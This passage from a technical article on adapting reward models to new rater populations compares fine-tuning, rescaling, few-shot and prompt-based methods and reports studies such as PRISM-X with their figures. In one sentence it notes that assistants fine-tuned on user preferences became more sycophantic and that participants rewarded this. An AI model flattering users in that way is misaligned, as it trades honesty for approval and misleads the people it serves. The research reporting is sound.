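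Rescaling also changes the strength of the training signal. Engineers usually train an assistant to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of one response over another by *e*^(*d*/*b*), where *d* is the difference between their scores and *b* is the strength of the penalty. With a penalty of strength 1, a two-point lead multiplies the odds by 7.4. Halving the scores lowers this factor to 2.7, so the assistant changes much less.

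### Fine-tuning with a penalty

Bayesian updating averages the source and local coefficients. Fitting a separate local model with billions of weights to 500 comparisons is impractical, but engineers can get a similar result by fine-tuning the borrowed model with a penalty.

Assume that, before seeing any local data, the engineers expect each of the target population's weights θ to follow a normal distribution centred on the source weight θₛ, with variance *s*². By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights after seeing the local comparisons are the ones that minimise

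$$L(\theta) = -\sum \log P_\theta(\text{rater's choice}) + \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_k (\theta_k - \theta_{s,k})^2$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss for a reward model. The second comes from the logarithm of the normal distribution and grows as the weights move away from their source values.

For a single weight, this gives the planners' formula. Near the local estimate θₜ, which has standard error σₜ, the first sum is roughly a constant plus (θ − θₜ)²/2σₜ². Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

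$$\theta = \frac{\theta_s/s^2 + \theta_t/\sigma_t^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\sigma_t^2}$$

If *s* is the source estimate's standard error, this is Bayesian updating. To allow for transfer bias, the engineers should use a larger *s*. Suppose a trait has a weight of 0.40 in the source model, and the estimate from local comparisons is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.15. The updated weight is 0.37 if *s* is 0.05, but 0.25 if *s* is 0.15.

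Engineers seldom know how precisely the source data determined each weight of a neural network. They can instead try several penalties and keep the one whose model best predicts held-out local comparisons. Stopping the fine-tuning early has a similar effect, as in Xie and colleagues' method for mixed logit.

The distance between two models' weights is also only a rough measure of how much their preferences differ, since very different weights can produce nearly the same scores. ANCHOR penalises changes in the model's internal representation of a response rather than in its weights, but this only slightly reduced the losses between datasets.

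### Measuring how much raters differ

A planner with one source city and one target city has to estimate the transfer bias from a single noisy difference. But preference datasets often contain many raters, so researchers can directly measure how much people vary.

*PEBS* does this for the way individuals use a rating scale. It predicts the score from 1 to 100 that a PRISM participant gives a response by multiplying the reward by that person's slope and adding that person's offset. Since each person rated few responses, it moves the individual estimates towards the population average:

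$$\alpha_j = \omega_j\,\alpha_j^{own} + (1-\omega_j)\,\alpha^{average} \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Here *V*ⱼ is the sampling variance of the person's own slope and τ² is the true variance of slopes between people. The formula is almost the same as the combined transfer estimator's, except that τ² comes from 1,394 raters, while the planner's equivalent comes from one pair of cities. A company with comparisons from twenty countries could estimate how much countries usually differ and use that to set the penalty for a twenty-first.

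With one slope and offset shared by everyone, the typical error was 25.5 points. Estimating them separately for each person reduced it to 23.7, and moving those estimates towards the average reduced it to 23.3. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, as adjusting them alone cut the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for slopes alone and 8.6% for both. The method needed at least five ratings per person to beat the shared slope and offset, and it made predictions worse for 28% of people.

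Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, as expected when only the scale changes, while the Bradley-Terry loss fell by 5.7%. *PEBS* links this drop to people with unusual offsets, but an offset cancels when the same person judges both responses, so the drop must come from the slopes.

### Training on both populations at once

In joint estimation, engineers would train one model on American and Indian comparisons together. The model would have a shared part and a smaller part for each country, and engineers would penalise the country parts so that they differ only where the data justify it.

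The closest published test uses individuals instead of countries, and assistants instead of reward models. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries in 2025, about two years after they had given their preferences. Each participant talked to four assistants without knowing which was which. Two were versions of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on PRISM's comparisons. One was trained on everyone's pooled choices, and the other had a learned code for each person as well as shared weights. To train the second, the researchers combined the loss using each person's own code with the loss using a generic code.

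| Assistant | Chosen after the first response | Rating after the conversation, relative to the unadapted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and personal parts | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unadapted | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled comparisons, and the personal part added only 1.5 points on the 100-point rating scale. This is broadly consistent with the finding that personal terms did not improve reward models on the same dataset.

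Length explains much of the pooled model's advantage. Its first responses averaged about 355 characters, versus 306 for the unadapted assistant, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, 49 extra characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25, compared with the pooled model's actual advantage of 1.31. A simple correction for length might therefore have achieved most of the gain in first choices. The personal version kept a significant advantage after adjusting for length.

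The results are also mild evidence that preferences last, since choices from 2023 still improved an assistant in 2025. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still applied. But these participants had supplied some of the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would suit people who hadn't. The fine-tuned assistants were also more sycophantic, and participants rewarded sycophancy.

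### Learning to adapt from a few examples

Another approach is to train a model on many populations so that it learns to adapt to a new one. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) presented an early version. It used a language model to convert each survey question and possible answer into a list of numbers, then trained a separate small transformer on many groups. For each group, the transformer saw how popular the answers to some questions were and predicted the popularity of the answers to the others. For a new group, the transformer needed only some example answers and no retraining.

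With 15 to 20 examples from each new group, the method matched the group's opinions better than prompting or fine-tuning did. It beat the next-best method by 7.1% on average for American demographic groups and by 8.4% for 14 countries. A reward model trained separately on each group's examples did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, which Zhao and colleagues suspected was due to overfitting.

Each of the fifteen examples recorded the share of a whole group that gave an answer, so a company would have to survey many people to collect them. The tests also covered only multiple-choice questions in English. Zhao and colleagues describe the transformer as a drop-in replacement for a reward model, but *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* argues that the transformer's separate module is awkward to fit into standard training.

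Later work has moved towards ordinary comparisons and individual users. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) proposes a reward model that adapts to unseen users from a few examples and tests it on PRISM and on summaries of Reddit posts.

Sun and colleagues' in-context reward adaptation also leaves the model's weights unchanged and supplies the new rater's comparisons as input. Their theoretical version averages the differences between the chosen and rejected responses, then applies a fixed rule learned from earlier raters.

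Such a rule can give misleading results when it uses only raters' choices. Suppose the responses in each pair differ by one unit of a single trait. A rater who gives the trait a weight of 1 picks the response with more of it 73% of the time, and one who gives it a weight of 4 does so 98% of the time. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, the averages are 0.46 and 0.96. The second rater's weight is four times as large, but the average is only about twice as large. With several traits, this compression can distort their relative importance.

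Using response times can undo the compression, because people decide faster when their preference is stronger. In the drift-diffusion model, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly twice the weight, so it is 2 for the first rater and 8 for the second.

| Raters tested | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar to the training raters | 93.6% | 87.8% |
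| Simulated, with new tastes | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Real food choices, new people, 4 examples | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Real food choices, new people, 8 examples | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Real food choices, new people, 16 examples | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The simulated results come from the simplified transformer that Sun and colleagues analyse mathematically, and the food results come from GPT-2. The large gain for new tastes comes entirely from synthetic data, with response times generated by the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes. Response times lowered accuracy for simulated raters like those in training. The food experiment used real people, but each had already rated every item, and the model received those ratings as input. A company doesn't have such ratings for chatbot responses.

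### Turning 500 judgments into 50,000

A company may have few local judgments but plenty of unlabelled pairs of responses. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a linear model on up to 500 labelled pairs to predict preferences from a language model's internal state. They then used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs and trained an assistant on those labels. This is similar to keeping a travel model's variables and re-estimating their coefficients locally, except that the variables here are a network's unnamed features.

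Most tests of the method used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When both methods had 500 real labels, training on the expanded labels beat direct training for four of the five assistants, though one of those wins was by only 0.4 percentage points. The expanded labels still won for four of the five when direct training had 1,000 real labels, but lost for all five when it had 2,500. Training the linear model on more than 500 pairs helped only a little.

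Another language model judged nearly all of these contests, and the labelled pairs came from the same dataset as the test prompts. The comparison therefore shows how to get more out of a small sample, but it doesn't show how to correct for a change of population.

Galatolo and Beloucif also tried the method on PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa. In six of eight comparisons, the method used only 500 of the group's labels but produced responses closer to the ones the group had preferred than a model trained on all of the labels did. They measured closeness by text similarity, which is weak evidence that young Africans would prefer the new responses.

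They also found that PRISM's chosen and rejected responses were easier to tell apart inside a language model before its usual preference training than after. If that holds more widely, a company adapting a model to an unusual population should start with a version from before that training.

### Stating the preference in the prompt

The cheapest method is to describe what the target population wants and have the reward model score responses against that description, without collecting any comparisons from that population. This can work only if the reward model follows such descriptions.

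*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the highest score to the answer that matches a request. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote a request that suited each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one request asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop.

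The best of 24 reward models ranked 70% of pairs correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The best score for picking the right answer out of four was 49%, where guessing would score 25%. When Zhou and Li phrased the same request in three ways, the reward model with the best pairwise accuracy gave the four answers the same ranking all three times in only 58% of cases. A much larger language model, asked to rank all four at once, was about as accurate but gave the same ranking in only 16% of cases.

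Language models wrote all the requests and answers, so the benchmark measures how well reward models follow explicit requests about style. People might also disagree about which of four correct answers best suits a request.

Improving a reward model by naming a population in the prompt is even harder, because the model must already have learned what that population likes. It is like adding a variable for the target city to a travel model without estimating its coefficient. In Elle's tests, such prompts usually made the match worse.

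In *PRISM-X*, assistants given a participant's demographics or a summary of their preferences did worse than the unadapted assistant, mostly because their responses were shorter. At the rate given earlier, a response 44 characters shorter, as theirs were, would have its odds of being chosen multiplied by 0.82. The actual figure was 0.80. The descriptions may have done no harm, but they had no visible benefit.

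### How many local comparisons does a check need?

Whichever method a company chooses, it has to hold back some comparisons to find out whether the method worked. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, the standard error of its measured accuracy on *n* independent pairs is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 pairs and 1.5 with 1,000. A score of 60% on 200 pairs is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 53% to 67%.

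The error is larger when the pairs come from few raters, because a model that mispredicts one of a rater's choices is more likely to mispredict others. With *m* pairs per rater and a correlation of ρ between the model's errors on the same rater's pairs, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.1, 1,000 pairs from 50 raters give a standard error of 2.6 points, about the same as 350 independent pairs would give. The same number of pairs from 500 raters gives 1.6 points, so it is better to recruit more raters than to ask the same ones for more judgments.

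Comparing two models on the same pairs reduces noise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the comparison. But if they disagree on 20% of pairs, a company still needs about 1,700 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point improvement at the 5% significance level.

Comparing many methods on a small test set also tends to overstate the accuracy of the best one. If six methods are equally good and any two disagree on 20% of 200 test pairs, the highest-scoring one will appear almost three percentage points more accurate than it is, on average. The company should therefore choose a method on one set of comparisons and measure its accuracy on another.

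Simulated users are a poor substitute for this data. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each PRISM-X participant and rank the four assistants based on the participant's own conversations. It identified the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings 69% of the time. The simulation recovered the broad order of the assistants but reversed the top two, so it could not have settled the close question of whether the personal part helped.

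### The missing comparison

Karasmaa compared these families of updating methods for travel models on one real target population, in Turku. No published study from 2026 appears to do the same for reward models. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* compares several methods using the same raters, but all the methods are forms of fine-tuning. *PRISM-X* compares more varied methods with real people, but it tests whole assistants rather than reward models.

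Such a study could start with one American reward model and a pool of Indian comparisons, with 2,000 from separate raters set aside for testing. The researchers would update the model with 100, 500 and 2,000 of the remaining comparisons, using trait corrections, rescaling, penalised fine-tuning and joint training. They would also test the unchanged model and one trained only on the Indian data. They would need to report log-likelihood as well as accuracy, because any benefit from rescaling would not appear in accuracy.

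Until someone does this, the arithmetic supports estimating only a multiplier and a few trait weights from the first few hundred comparisons. With around 500 comparisons, a linear model on fixed features is a reasonable next step. Fine-tuning on local comparisons has the most direct evidence from real raters, but it barely improved the stronger of the two reward models in the tests across seven countries. Switching to a better source model may therefore help more than any of these corrections.
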